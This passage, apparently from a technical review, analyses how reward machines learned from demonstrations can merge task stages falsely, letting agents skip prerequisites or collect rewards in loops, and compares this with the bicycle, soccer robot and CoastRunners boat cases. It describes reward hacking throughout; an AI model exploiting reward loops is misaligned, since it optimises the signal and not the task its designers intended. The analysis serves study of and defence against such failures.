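Suppose an expert demonstrates the key-and-door task once, fetching the key (k) and then opening the door (d). If the last event is given a reward of 1, this demonstration is the same as the first sample in the worked example, and RPNI returns the one-state machine that rewards every d. An agent trained on this machine goes straight to the door and keeps reopening it. If each event takes one step, the machine gives the agent a score of 100 in a 100-step episode, but gives the demonstration only 1. In the true task the agent earns nothing, because it never fetches the key.

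More demonstrations don't help if the expert always does the task properly. The expert may pick up two or three keys, then opens the door once and stops. In every demonstration, k earns 0 and d earns 1, so the one-state machine fits any number of them. Extra demonstrations can even make the false merge look better supported. With kd and kkd in the sample, merging the state after k with the start compares two pairs of rewards. Both pairs match, so EDSM would give the merge two points.

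Ending the episode at the first reward stops the agent from collecting the reward repeatedly, but the agent still skips the prerequisite of fetching the key. This is because, at γ = 0.99, going straight to the door is worth 1 in the learned machine and fetching the key first is worth 0.99.

Using an automaton learned from demonstrations as the reward always meets one of the four conditions for an exploit, because the automaton's reward drives the policy. The agent's own traces can't expose an error in the automaton, since their rewards come from the automaton and so always match it. Someone has to check separately whether the agent completes the real task.

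### A robot arm that stacks blocks

Camacho, Varley and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*, build reward machines from demonstrations for a simulated robot arm with a camera above its workspace. Hand-coded detectors turn each situation into a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the red block is in the gripper or on the table. Each combination of features that occurs in a demonstration becomes one machine state, without any search for merges. The program connects two states if one directly follows the other in some demonstration.

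The machine's state therefore depends only on the current detector readings, so two stages of a task share a state whenever their readings are the same. Camacho and colleagues assume that the task doesn't depend on history and that the features distinguish goal states from all others. Stacking meets both conditions because a finished tower is visible. The key-and-door task might not meet them, because if the door closed by itself and the key returned to its hook, the room would look the same before and after the task, and "finished" would share a state with "not started".

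The rewards come from a potential. Let dist(u) be the smallest number of steps from state u to a goal in the graph of demonstrated states. The potential of u is γ^dist(u), which is 1 at a goal and smaller further away. Moving from u to u′ gives

γ · γ^dist(u′) − γ^dist(u).

A step towards the goal gives a reward of 0, and staying put or moving away gives a negative reward. The stacking task uses γ = 0.7. A robot that holds one block and only has to place it on the other is one step from the goal. Placing it correctly gives 0, and trying to pick up the other block gives −0.21. Putting the block back on the table gives −0.357 and picking it up again gives 0, so the robot loses 0.357 each time it puts the block down and picks it up again.

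No loop in such a machine can give a positive total reward, because the rewards over a closed loop add up to −(1 − γ) times the sum of the potentials along it, and all the potentials are positive. Even if the machine has merged the wrong stages, the robot can re-enter a completed stage but can't gain reward overall by doing so. Camacho and colleagues mention the negative rewards for looping and moving away but don't discuss false merges.

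In this design, shaping is the whole reward. It still favours finishing because the episode ends at the goal, where the potential is 1. A robot that reaches the goal after n steps gets a discounted total of γⁿ minus the starting potential, while one that never reaches it gets the negative of the starting potential. If episodes continued after the goal, every behaviour would have the same total, so the reward would no longer favour finishing.

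The robot could still skip a prerequisite. If it had to clean blocks before stacking them but no detector registered cleaning, a tower of dirty blocks would count as the goal, and the robot would save time by not cleaning them. Camacho and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the features are rich enough.

They tested four versions of deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of picking or placing at each point of the image. One version had only a reward at the goal, one added the machine's rewards, one added the machine's state as an input, and the last added both. The version with both did best at stacking two red blocks. Without the machine's state, the network's estimates hardly distinguished when to pick from when to place. With both blocks on the table, it estimated the value of the best pick as −0.073 and the best place as −0.090, while the correct values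 are 0 and −0.147. With the machine's state, its estimates were −0.021 and −0.152.

In a longer task, the robot had to put three coloured blocks into their bins. With both the machine's rewards and its state, the robot learned a good policy in 2,000 training steps. With the rewards alone, it needed 10,000 steps to reach an acceptable success rate, and with the state alone it never learned a good policy. Camacho and colleagues measured how often the robot completed the task, so a robot that collected learned reward without finishing would have counted as a failure.

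### What an expert's policy reveals

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, distinguish stages by how an expert behaves in them. Their program is given the event that each place produces. The 2026 study by Shehab and colleagues builds on this method and also infers the events.

As in the 2026 study, if the expert behaves differently at the same place after two histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. Halfway between the key and the door, for example, an expert without the key will probably turn towards the key, and one with it towards the door. The policy gives the probability of every action there after every event history, whereas one successful trace may pass the halfway point only once and doesn't show what the expert would do after a mistake.

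Two histories may belong to different stages of the task even if the expert behaves identically after both. The program searches for the smallest automaton that separates every pair of histories proven to belong to different stages, so it may merge any other pair.

Both studies limit the length of the histories to S × u², where S is the number of places and u is the maximum number of machine states. This is enough because the true machine and the learned machine, run side by side, have at most S × u² combinations of their states and the agent's place. A longer history must reach some combination twice, and cutting out the part in between gives a shorter history that ends in the same combination. So if the learned machine wrongly joins two long histories, it also joins two short ones that the expert's behaviour already distinguishes.

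Much shorter histories were enough in the experiments. On the patrol task, where the limit is 256, histories of six events determined the machine completely. Adding a hallway between the rooms raised this to nine, because the agent has to pass through the hallway on every trip. Stacking three blocks in a given order, a task with 60 possible arrangements, also needed nine.

A separate step then finds rewards that make the expert's policy optimal. Shehab and colleagues prove that, with long enough histories, an optimal agent using the learned machine behaves exactly as the expert does in the same environment. This guarantee protects against exploits better than a perfect fit to recorded rewards does. The one-state machine for the key-and-door task would not meet this requirement, because its best policy, unlike the expert's, ignores the key.

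But the guarantee covers behaviour in tasks that never end, and many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. Adding 0.1 to every transition changes no decision in an endless task, because at γ = 0.99 every policy gains the same 10. Nobody can therefore tell from the expert's policy whether the learned machine contains this extra reward. The extra reward would change the best policy if a developer reused the machine in episodes that end when the door opens. Fetching the key and opening the door immediately would then give about 1.2, while wandering forever would give 10.

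One experiment produced a false merge. A robot has to build two arrangements of blocks in order without passing through a forbidden one. Success gives a reward of 1 at every later step. Passing through the forbidden arrangement counts as failure and gives 0.2 once, then nothing. The expert acts at random after success and after failure, since its actions no longer affect the reward. The true machine has four states, but the program found a machine with three that fits the expert's policy. Success and failure are the only states it could have merged, because the expert behaves differently in the others. When the program could use four states, more than 1,000 machines fitted the policy at the same history length.

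An agent trained on the three-state machine could still behave well, because the transitions into the joined state can carry different rewards, with a large one for the correct final arrangement and a small one for the forbidden arrangement. But if a developer discarded those rewards and gave 1 for every step in the final state, the agent would earn as much for failing as for succeeding. In the key-and-door task, the expert acts at random only in the finished stage, so with enough histories the method wouldn't produce a machine in which an agent could start again for another reward.

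When the program has only recordings, it estimates the expert's probabilities by counting. It treats two histories as different only if the estimates differ by more than chance is likely to explain. With four possible actions and an allowed error of 0.001, it needs at least 21 visits to the same place after each history to tell them apart, even if the expert never takes the same action after both. If only half of the expert's choices change, it needs at least 82. A single demonstration therefore can't prove that any two stages differ.

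Shehab and colleagues tried this method on a simulated robot arm that touches three coloured targets in order. From a million recorded runs, the program derived 1,472 pairs of histories that it classified as different, and 1.9% of these were wrong. No machine satisfied all the pairs, so the program searched for machines that satisfied as many as possible and found two that did equally well. They also applied the method to 200 recordings of thirsty mice in a maze and found one two-state machine, which matches the animals' habit of heading for water first and then exploring or going home. Nobody knows a true machine for the mice, so this result is harder to check. These experiments test which machines fit the behaviour, but not what a new agent does when it learns from the machines' rewards.

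### Learning the automaton through a hidden Markov model

Abate, Almulla and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models*, start from random exploration with observed rewards instead of demonstrations. They intend the automaton for later training, including in other environments, where it could become the agent's reward. The method has three steps:

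1. The program treats the automaton's state as hidden and the agent's place and reward as visible. An algorithm called Baum-Welch adjusts the probabilities of moving between combined states until the recorded sequences are as likely as possible.
2. If one event leads from a combined state to several others, those must share an automaton state, because the automaton is deterministic. The program joins them, a procedure that Abate and colleagues call Cone Lumping.
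3. For each kind of event, the program assumes that the event has no effect and merges the states it connects. It keeps the result if the smaller automaton still gives the right outcome for every recorded sequence.

Cone Lumping makes only the merges that determinism forces, much like folding, but the first and third steps can both join different stages. Baum-Welch needs a guess at the number of automaton states, and the guess must be no lower than the true number. Abate and colleagues base it on how many different kinds of event a successful episode requires, which can be too low if the same event has to happen twice. The bridge task from Xu and colleagues' crafting world needs wood, iron, wood again and a factory, which makes three kinds of event but five stages. With too few hidden states, the model must use one state for several stages.

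The third step can remove a real prerequisite. Abate and colleagues designed it for environments where the agent always crosses some irrelevant feature just before reaching the goal. The rewards can't show whether crossing that feature is necessary, and Abate and colleagues prove that in general no one can verify the automaton from such data. Their program treats the feature as irrelevant if the recordings are consistent with that.

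Suppose the key lies on the only path to the door and episodes end when the door opens. Every recorded success then includes the key, so the program can remove the key from the automaton without contradicting any recording. In a building with a second path, the automaton would reward the agent for opening the door without the key. Abate and colleagues don't report such a case, but it follows from their procedure. They use a key and a door as an example of knowledge an agent could carry from one house to another.

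Their definition gives a reward of 1 for every transition into the accepting state, including a transition from that state to itself, so an automaton that stays there gives a reward at every step until the episode ends. A task that gives only one reward needs a separate state for what comes after success. If the recordings stop at success, the method's third step could merge that state with the accepting one.

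Abate and colleagues' recordings contain many failures, which expert demonstrations usually lack. They found that exploration was sufficient when the agent completed the task in 20 to 50% of episodes. They tested errands such as getting coffee and then going upstairs, on grids of up to 5 × 5 cells and with automata of three to five states. Their method succeeded on the five-state task in the smallest grid, where a SAT-based method timed out after 150,000 seconds. The experiments measured how long it took to learn the automaton, so they don't show how an agent would behave if the automaton supplied its reward.

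### Looking for a documented exploit

A search of arXiv for papers since January 2025 found none that documents an agent exploiting a learned reward machine. This is weak evidence that exploits are rare, because one search can miss papers and few experiments could have revealed an exploit. Camacho and colleagues' reward formula rules out profitable loops, while Shehab and colleagues and Abate and colleagues mainly evaluated the automata themselves.

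*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) comes close to the required test. A language model writes a reward machine from a description of the task, and a second model detects events from images. The agent then learns from the machine's output. In 114 of 120 runs, the generated machine was equivalent to one written by an expert, and the other six were malformed. But the agents trained on the expert-written machines, so the experiment doesn't show how a mistake in a generated machine would affect an agent.

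Errors in recognising events reduced success. A robot that had to close and lock a drawer and a window succeeded in 53% of trials, compared with 97% when the program had the correct events. Parac and Ardon attribute the drop to the difficulty of recognising a closed drawer or window in the images. They don't report that the robot learned to trigger false events for reward.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) examines a related failure, in which an agent relies on a shortcut that correlates with reward. The agent can't see the automaton that determines its reward, so it must learn what to remember. In these experiments the automaton is correct and the researchers know it exactly, so any mistake is in the agent's memory, not the reward.

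## Tests of rules that keep task stages apart

An agent whose only reward comes from a learned machine can't discover a false loop, so the program that infers the machine has to avoid the false merge. Besides rejecting merges that contradict recorded rewards, the program can require positive evidence for a merge or forbid machines that allow certain event sequences or have certain shapes. Most experiments with such rules test a whole learning system, so they provide little evidence about any single rule. The key-and-door task, in which only the first door visit (d) after picking up a key (k) earns a reward, is small enough to try each rule by hand.

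### A minimum score for each merge

EDSM performs the best-supported merges first, but it performs unsupported ones when nothing better is left. Hammerschmidt and colleagues built an interactive version that lets an expert step in at that point. Before each merge, the program shows the current machine and lists the possible merges by score. The user can choose one, undo earlier merges, add constraints or set a minimum score.

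The test used 1,000 sequences drawn from a small Mealy machine. Without intervention, the program made 39 merges and returned a machine that was too general. The 33rd and 35th merges had a score of zero, while the other 37 had scores between 10 and 1,036. With a minimum score of 10, the program recovered the original machine.

This is a single example, and Hammerschmidt and colleagues hadn't yet formally measured the benefit of having a user step in. The example also doesn't show which minimum to choose. To get the right machine without a user, they set the minimum to 50 and add thresholds for how often states and symbols occur.

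In the key-and-door task, a program could require one or two matching pairs of rewards before each merge. The table lists the shortest false reward loop in the resulting machine.

| Traces | No minimum | One match | Two matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| kd | d | none (3 states) | none (3 states) |
| kd, d | k, d | none (4 states) | none (4 states) |
| kd, d, kdkd | d, after a key | k, d, k (4 states) | none (6 states) |
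| kd, d, kdkd, kdd | k, d, d or k, d, k | k, d, k (5 states) | none (7 states) |
| the seven-trace sample | none (3 states) | none (3 states) | none (5 states) |

Requiring one match still leaves a loop in two of the samples. The state after kdk belongs to the finished stage, but its one recorded reward, a 0 for d, matches the start state's reward for d. Requiring two matches removes every loop, but on the first four samples the program then makes no merges and returns the prefix tree, which predicts nothing beyond the recorded traces. On the seven-trace sample, which is enough for plain RPNI, the same rule prevents the state after kk from merging with "has key", because only one pair of rewards supports that correct merge. The machine then has no transition for anything that follows two keys and an opened door.

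Counting only matches between nonzero rewards wouldn't help. The finished stage never earns a reward, so its histories could never merge with each other.

A minimum score works worst with demonstrations, where extra examples can raise the score of a false merge. If an expert performs the task with one key, then with two, and so on up to n keys, merging "has key" with "not started" scores 2(n − 1). With seven keys the score is 12, which is higher than the minimum that repaired the Mealy machine.

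### Checking short sequences of events

Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, in *Symbolic Task Inference in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe DeepSynth, a method that helps agents in games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge. It infers an automaton from sequences of labels, without rewards. All the traces are examples of what can happen and none is an example of what can't, so an automaton with one state that allows every sequence always fits. DeepSynth avoids this result with a repeated check:

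1. A SAT solver finds the smallest automaton that fits the traces.
2. The program looks for sequences of l labels that the automaton allows but that occur nowhere in the traces.
3. It adds constraints that forbid these sequences and searches again, allowing one more state whenever the search fails.

A larger l makes the automaton follow the traces more closely.

When demonstrations stop at success, the check rules out every loop through the reward. In the traces kd and kkd, nothing follows d, so with l = 2 the program forbids any continuation after the door opens. The agent can still skip the key. An automaton that starts in a state where both k and d are possible, and stops after d, allows only the pairs kk and kd, and both occur in the traces. The check misses the error, which is in the first event, because it ignores where in a trace a sequence occurs. A developer could fix this by adding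 a start marker to every trace. The check would then forbid d directly after the marker, because no demonstration contains that pair.

The same check may have no effect on more varied recordings. In the key-and-door task, the agent can pick up keys and visit the door in any order, and the seven-trace sample already contains all four pairs of events. A check with a two-event window therefore rules out nothing, and even the one-state automaton passes.

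The check becomes useful again if the labels include the reward, so that a rewarded d and an unrewarded d count as different events. The true task allows 7 of the 9 possible pairs. It never allows a rewarded d directly after another d, rewarded or not. If the traces contain all seven allowed pairs, a window of two detects the loop that rewards every d in a row. It misses the loop k, d, because a rewarded d can follow a k and a k can follow a rewarded d. A window of three detects this loop because it contains a rewarded d, a k and another rewarded d, a sequence that never happens in the true task. A window of three misses both three-event loops, k, d, d and k, d, k, because each of their three-event pieces occurs somewhere in the true task, for example before the first success or after it. Detecting them takes a window of four. In this task, a window of l events is sure to detect a rewarded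 loop of up to l − 1 events, because a window that long can contain two of the loop's rewards.

Longer windows need more data, because the check also rejects the true machine if the traces lack any sequence that machine allows. The four traces from the worked example contain only four of the seven allowed pairs, so a window of two rejects both the false three-state machine and the true one. The program would then produce a machine with no false loop but also no transition after any unrewarded visit to the door. The seven-trace sample contains all seven pairs, so the true machine passes with a window of two. It fails with a window of three because the sample contains only 10 of the 16 allowed triples. For example, no trace contains three keys in a row.

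*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* considers a similar check for its own method and says that choosing l is difficult and depends on the task.

DeepSynth can also cut long traces into overlapping segments of w labels and require the automaton to fit only the segments. The running time then grows linearly with the length of the trace. But if w or more events lie between the reward and a failed second attempt, no segment contains both, and the evidence against the loop is lost.

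Hasanbeig and colleagues report that DeepSynth needed about a hundredth of the training iterations that deep reinforcement learning needed on its own. That comparison covers the whole method, so it doesn't measure how many wrong automata the check prevented.

### Rules about the order of events

A developer often knows something about a task that the traces don't show, such as that a key must come before the door. Hasanbeig and colleagues mention versions of EDSM, by Walkinshaw and colleagues, that use known temporal behaviour to prevent overgeneralization when the data contain no negative examples, but point out that this behaviour must be known in advance.

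The rule has to cover rewards as well as events. "k always precedes d" is false in the key-and-door task, because the agent can visit the door first and get no reward. "k precedes every rewarded d" is correct. It rules out only the first of the four machines from the worked example, the one that rewards every d, because the other three already require a key before the first reward. With kd as the only trace, a program that follows the rule keeps the "has key" state separate from the start state, but then merges the state after kd with the start. The resulting machine no longer rewards a door visit without a key, but it contains the loop k, d and gives a reward on every repeat.

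A stricter rule could require a new key between any two rewarded visits. This rule would also exclude the machine that rewards every d after a key, but it would permit the laps k, d and k, d, d, in which the agent picks up a new key each time.

The only rule that excludes all the loops is that once a d has earned a reward, no later d earns one. If RPNI rejects any merge that breaks this rule or the rule about the key, it keeps all three stages apart when given only the trace kd. Given the four traces of the worked example, it learns the correct machine, except that it still doesn't cover a second key before the door. The states after kdk and kdd can no longer merge with the start, because repeating the task would then earn another reward, so both merge with the finished stage.

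A program can check this rule for all sequences, whatever their length. It keeps a flag for whether a d has already earned a reward and explores every reachable combination of machine state and flag. A machine with n states has at most 2n combinations. The machine breaks the rule if, in any reachable combination, the flag is set and another d would earn a reward.

The developer can also tell the program which histories belong together. Hammerschmidt and colleagues let the user force merges, and they cite experiments by Lambeau and colleagues (2008) in which mandatory merges helped. In the key-and-door task, a developer could declare that all histories from the rewarded d onward belong to one stage. The program would then learn the correct machine from kd, d and kdkd, again except for the second key. The forced merge joins the states after kd, kdk and kdkd before the program compares any of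 them with the start. The single failed lap then counts as evidence about all three states, whereas plain RPNI used it only for the state after kd. At least one trace must continue after success, because with only kd and d the finished stage has no recorded continuation and still merges with the start.

These rules work because they supply the missing fact, but they do harm if that fact is wrong. In the coffee task, a rule that only one delivery earns a reward would forbid the correct merge after the first delivery. Once a trace contained two rewarded deliveries, no machine could satisfy both the rule and the trace.

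### Final states and bans on cycles

Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020) take another approach in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*. They learn machines with an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failure, neither of which has a transition to any other state. The machine gives a reward of 1 on entering the accepting state from another state, and 0 otherwise, so no cycle can contain a reward.

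Their learning program never proposes a transition from a state to itself, but implicit self-loops still occur because the machine stays in its current state when none of that state's outgoing transitions applies to the current events. These loops are harmless because they give no reward.

The fixed final state greatly reduces the data that the key-and-door task requires. If the program is given the rule that a reward of 1, and nothing else, always leads to a final state with no way out, then the traces kd and d, with their rewards, are enough to exclude every false loop. The smallest machine that fits them has three states. Apart from the effect of a second key, which neither trace records, the traces leave open only where an early d leads. The machine is right if d leads back to the start, but if d leads to "has key", the agent can skip the key by visiting the door twice. Adding the trace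 dd, with its rewards, rules out that error.

In Xu and colleagues' machines for tasks with a single reward, final states allow only a self-loop that gives no reward. These machines have the same protection, but only if the program enforces this restriction while it searches.

#### Skipped prerequisites

The fixed ending doesn't prevent skips. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues show a grid in which the agent can't reach the office without first passing the coffee, so the smallest automaton for bringing coffee to the office requires only reaching the office. They address this by recording traces in many grids, so that the agent can reach the office without coffee in some of them. They generate these grids at random and don't guarantee that every useful situation occurs.

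In their method, the automaton must accept traces that end in success, reject those that end in failure, and neither accept nor reject unfinished ones. In a task of visiting four places in order, about one successful trace was usually enough. The other examples were failures and unfinished attempts, which can show that an agent has not yet done enough.

#### The experiments with acyclic automata

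Furelos-Blanco and colleagues can also forbid the automaton from returning to any state it has left. They describe this rule as a way to shrink the search when a task doesn't need cycles. The rule adds no protection against reward loops in their design, because the accepting state already ensures that no cycle gives a reward. It would matter if a designer added a bonus for each new stage, because an agent could collect the bonus repeatedly by going round a cycle that otherwise gives no reward.

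One of their own learning methods avoids that problem in another way. It trains a separate policy for each subgoal and gives that policy an extra reward of 1 when it reaches the subgoal. Nothing that happens after that counts toward the policy's value. A second policy chooses among the subgoals and learns from the task's own reward. The agent therefore gains nothing by reaching the same subgoal repeatedly.

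In the office experiments, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues trained the program on 50 random grids over 10,000 episodes and averaged the results of 20 runs. Agents that learned their automata eventually performed about as well as agents with hand-written ones. They sometimes took longer, especially in the task with four places, where the program had to relearn the automaton several times. All the runs banned cycles, so the results show that agents can perform well in such tasks under the ban, but not how much the ban contributes. Episodes also ended at success, so an agent could not repeat the task within an episode.

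#### Tasks that should pay repeatedly

A general ban on cycles makes some tasks impossible to represent. The true coffee machine has two states and goes round its cycle once for every order served. Without cycles, each rewarded delivery has to lead to a new state. A machine that behaves correctly for n orders then needs 2n + 1 states, n with an order open and n + 1 without. Five orders take 11 states, and the sixth delivery brings no reward because there are no states left. For a patrol of four places, n rounds take 4n + 1 states instead of 4.

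The ban also excludes cycles that give no reward but are part of the task. For example, if the agent can drop the key into a river, the machine should go from "has key" back to "not started". An acyclic machine would need another copy of the early stages for each lost key.

A narrower ban fits the key-and-door task better. It allows cycles, but none that include a transition with a positive reward. The river is then no problem, and every false loop in the worked example is still impossible. A ban that allows all self-loops is too weak, because a machine with one state could still reward every d. Even the narrower ban is wrong for coffee deliveries. Since the traces kd and d fit both tasks, the developer has to specify which kind of task it is.

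### Traces generated from the current machine

The rules so far restrict which machines the program may return. A program can also add examples to the record. Prob-IRM, the method in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, does this in two ways.

The first is cautious. When an episode succeeds, the program also stores the beginnings of its trace as unfinished attempts, since the task wasn't complete at those points. From the trace kd, it learns that k alone isn't enough. This helps prevent machines that signal success too early, but it can't show that d alone isn't enough, because d isn't a beginning of kd.

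The second way is to generate traces from the current machine, to cover routes and failures that a trained agent rarely records. The learner might otherwise treat these rare traces as noise, since its event detectors are unreliable. The program lists the current machine's paths to success and failure and turns every subsequence of each path's steps into a trace. It labels each trace as a success, a failure or unfinished according to the state the current machine ends in.

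A generated trace repeats the current machine's prediction, whether or not it is correct. If the machine accepts d without a key, the program adds d to its examples as a success.

Recorded traces carry more weight than generated ones. The program samples ten possible readings of each recorded trace to allow for detection errors, and it gives each generated trace a quarter of the weight of one reading. If the detectors are certain, one recorded visit to the door without a key has 40 times the weight of one generated trace. Two features of the method reduce this advantage. The program weights each class of example inversely to its frequency, so a generated success can count for much more when real successes are rare. The published pseudocode also adds generated traces after every episode. If each addition counts, 40 episodes without a real contradiction can cancel one recorded contradiction,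 before class weights are applied.

The test for accepting a new machine also favours the old one. A new machine replaces the current one only if it scores better, and the score combines the machine's size with the weight of the examples it gets wrong. The current machine fits all the traces generated from it, so a corrected machine starts with a penalty for every generated trace that repeats the error.

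A skip that the agent exploits should still disappear, because nearly every episode would contradict it. An error on a route the agent no longer uses could last much longer, because the generated traces keep supporting it and no new recorded traces contradict it.

Prob-IRM itself can't preserve a false reward loop, because its machines have final states with no way out. The agent is unsure which state the machine is in, so its reward at each step is the increase in its belief that it has succeeded, minus the increase in its belief that it has failed. These rewards add up to at most 1 over an episode, however often the agent repeats its actions. The agent can still become more confident without learning anything new. In one example, the detector gives a probability of 0.65 that the agent has found coffee. If the agent stays in the same place and receives the same reading twice more, its belief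 rises to 0.88 and then 0.96. This had little practical effect in the paper's experiments.

A machine that can give reward repeatedly poses a more direct danger. If a program used this technique with the two-state machine learned from kd and d to generate a second lap, it would add the trace kdkd with rewards 0, 1, 0, 1. The real rewards are 0, 1, 0, 0. An exact learner such as RPNI couldn't fit both traces, while a learner with weighted examples might keep the false one. A program could avoid this by deleting every generated trace that a recorded trace contradicts, but only if the agent had tried a second lap.

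The paper tested the technique by switching it off in one task. The agent had to touch balls of four colours in order, and the detector for the first colour was right 80% of the time. Adding generated traces made learning substantially faster. The comparison measured the agents' reward, so it doesn't show whether the traces also preserved mistakes.

Another of the paper's tests varied the total weight of the examples, which the learner balances against the size of the machine. When the weight was low, the learner selected machines that were too small, and agents did not reliably collect coffee and mail. Higher weights improved performance but made the results more variable.

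Tolerating errors also means a correction may not last. The paper constructs a noise-free case in which the agent can succeed by visiting either of two places. Recognizing both places is penalized more than ignoring the rarer one, so the program alternates between a machine that accepts only the first place and one that accepts only the second. Eventually, each switch takes more new traces than the one before. The tenth machine requires 7 new traces, and the hundredth requires about 500 million. According to the paper, endless switching is unlikely in practice.

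## Reward loops observed with hand-written rewards

The experiments with learned automata don't document an agent exploiting a false reward loop, but agents have exploited similar loops in hand-written rewards. The best-known cases involve a bicycle, a soccer player and a racing boat.

### The bicycle

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent trained to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen quotes the paper's explanation that "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

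A simplified version of the rule shows how much an agent can earn by riding in circles. Suppose it gets one point for every metre it moves closer to a distant goal and loses none for moving away. On a circle with a radius of 50 metres, each 314-metre lap takes it 100 metres closer to the goal and 100 metres back, so it earns 100 points per lap. Riding straight to a goal one kilometre away earns 1,000 points once, and the circling agent matches that after ten laps.

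Under this simplified reward, the agent would score higher by riding almost to the goal and circling there than by circling around the start, because it would also collect the points for the ride. If the real reward worked in roughly this way, the agent settled into a rewarding loop without finding the best one.

The repair that Klassen presents is a potential that rises towards the goal, so that riding away costs as much as riding back earns.

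Later accounts of the bicycle often differ in detail from what Randløv and Alstrøm wrote. For example, Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, attributes the circling to a bonus for balancing, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes small circles that earned a reward for moving near the goal.

### The soccer player

The soccer case comes from Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 paper on shaping. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, a soccer-playing robot received a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate rapidly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same behaviour only as a possibility. These accounts give no figures, so they don't show how much reward the robot earned this way or whether it could have learned to score goals.

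Turning the bonus into a potential fixes this loop too, because the agent then gains when it makes contact with the ball and loses the same amount when it breaks contact. *Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that, for agents that keep a separate estimate for every state, adding a potential is equivalent to using it as the starting value of those estimates. The bonus then works as an initial guess that being at the ball is useful, and experience can correct that guess. Parr adds that any shaping reward that isn't potential-based changes the best policy in some environment.

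*Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (2016) reports a similar failure in simulated soccer. A striker received small rewards for moving to the ball and for dribbling from far away, and a penalty at every step because its team was losing. An ordinary learning agent ended up standing on the ball, and averaged 1.7 goals and a reward of −0.3.

This agent would have earned more by scoring than by looping. Its average reward was negative, although a loop needs a positive net reward to attract an agent that knows all its options. The striker hadn't learned to score, and the penalty applied whether it stood on the ball or wandered, so the small rewards were enough to keep it on the ball. A penalty for each step therefore discourages looping only if the agent has learned a behavior that earns more.

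The paper's own method gives the agent a target level of reward. Standing on the ball fell short of the target, so the agent kept searching and learned to score, averaging 74 goals. The method wouldn't work against a loop that earns more than the intended behaviour, because the agent could reach the target by looping.

### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course.

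The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. OpenAI says this was also more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's behaviour to a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based. But in OpenAI's account, the game's score came from the targets themselves, which weren't an addition to a reward for finishing. Adding a potential-based reward to that score would leave circling as the best policy. To change that, a designer would have to reward finishing separately and turn the targets into a potential, so that the agent gains reward when it knocks down a target and loses the same amount when the target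 reappears.

OpenAI suggested three other remedies but didn't report a test of any of them:

- **Demonstrations:** the agent imitates human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the course.
- **Human feedback:** people evaluate the agent's episodes or share control with it. OpenAI thought that very little feedback might have stopped the circling.
- **Transfer from similar games:** the agent infers from many racing games that finishing matters. OpenAI warned that such an inferred reward could be wrong in a new game.

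An agent that directly imitated a recorded race would avoid looping in the lagoon. But if a program turns human demonstrations or feedback into a reward to maximise, that reward can create new loops. Feedback can produce the positive circuits that Knox and Stone describe, and demonstrations can produce a loop if the program merges states falsely.

### Comparing written and learned loops

The table compares the three classic cases with the two-state machine that RPNI learned from the traces kd and d, where k means picking up a key and d means opening the door.

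| Case | What earns the reward | History missing from the reward | What allows another reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | getting closer to the goal | the agent has covered this ground before | riding away costs nothing |
| Soccer player | touching the ball | the agent has touched it before | the agent breaks contact |
| Boat | hitting a target | the agent has hit this target before | the target reappears |
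| Key-and-door machine | opening the door after picking up a key | the task is already finished | the agent picks up another key |

A reward machine with one state could express each of the three hand-written rewards. For the bicycle, it would read events such as "closer" and "farther". The machine that RPNI learned from kd alone also has one state.

In the classic cases, each lap of the loop undoes whatever earned the reward. The bicycle loses the ground it gained, the soccer player loses contact with the ball, and the targets come back. A designer can subtract the reward at that moment without keeping a record of the past. In the key-and-door task, picking up another key doesn't undo the first opening, so the reward has to depend on a record that the task is finished. A missing record of earlier rewards therefore explains the key-and-door machine better than it explains the bicycle, where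 a missing penalty explains the behaviour equally well.

In an example from Klassen, an agent has to collect four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal, and the designer includes the flags collected so far in the agent's state. The shaping potential depends on how many of these subgoals the agent has accomplished, and returning to an old flag doesn't raise that number.

The omissions also arise differently. Randløv and Alstrøm wrote the bicycle's reward rule, and anyone who reads it can see that it doesn't penalize riding away. In the key-and-door machine, the merging rule joined the finished stage to the unstarted one because the traces contained no second lap, and nobody decided that the two should be treated as the same. The resulting machine still reproduces every recorded reward.

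The boat race resembles both, because people wrote the game's score, but OpenAI adopted it assuming it would reflect finishing the race. That assumption was reasonable for ordinary racing, since the targets lie along the route. Recordings of people trying to win probably wouldn't have exposed the problem, just as demonstrations that stop when the door opens don't show what a second lap earns.

The bicycle and the boat are good evidence that learning agents can find loops that their designers overlooked. This should also apply to learned machines, because an agent maximises the reward it receives whether a person or a program chose the rule behind it. But the cases don't show how often state merging creates such loops, since no program inferred these rewards from traces. They also don't show how often hand-written rewards create them, because striking failures are more likely to be retold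 and these accounts don't include how many other rewards worked as intended.

### Learning the bicycle's rule by state merging

A small example, worked out by hand, shows that RPNI could learn the same faulty rule that Randløv and Alstrøm wrote. Suppose event c means that the bicycle gets 20 metres closer to the goal, and f means that it gets 20 metres farther away. The designer wants to reward progress only once, so a c event earns 1 if it brings the bicycle closer than ever before, and every other event earns 0.

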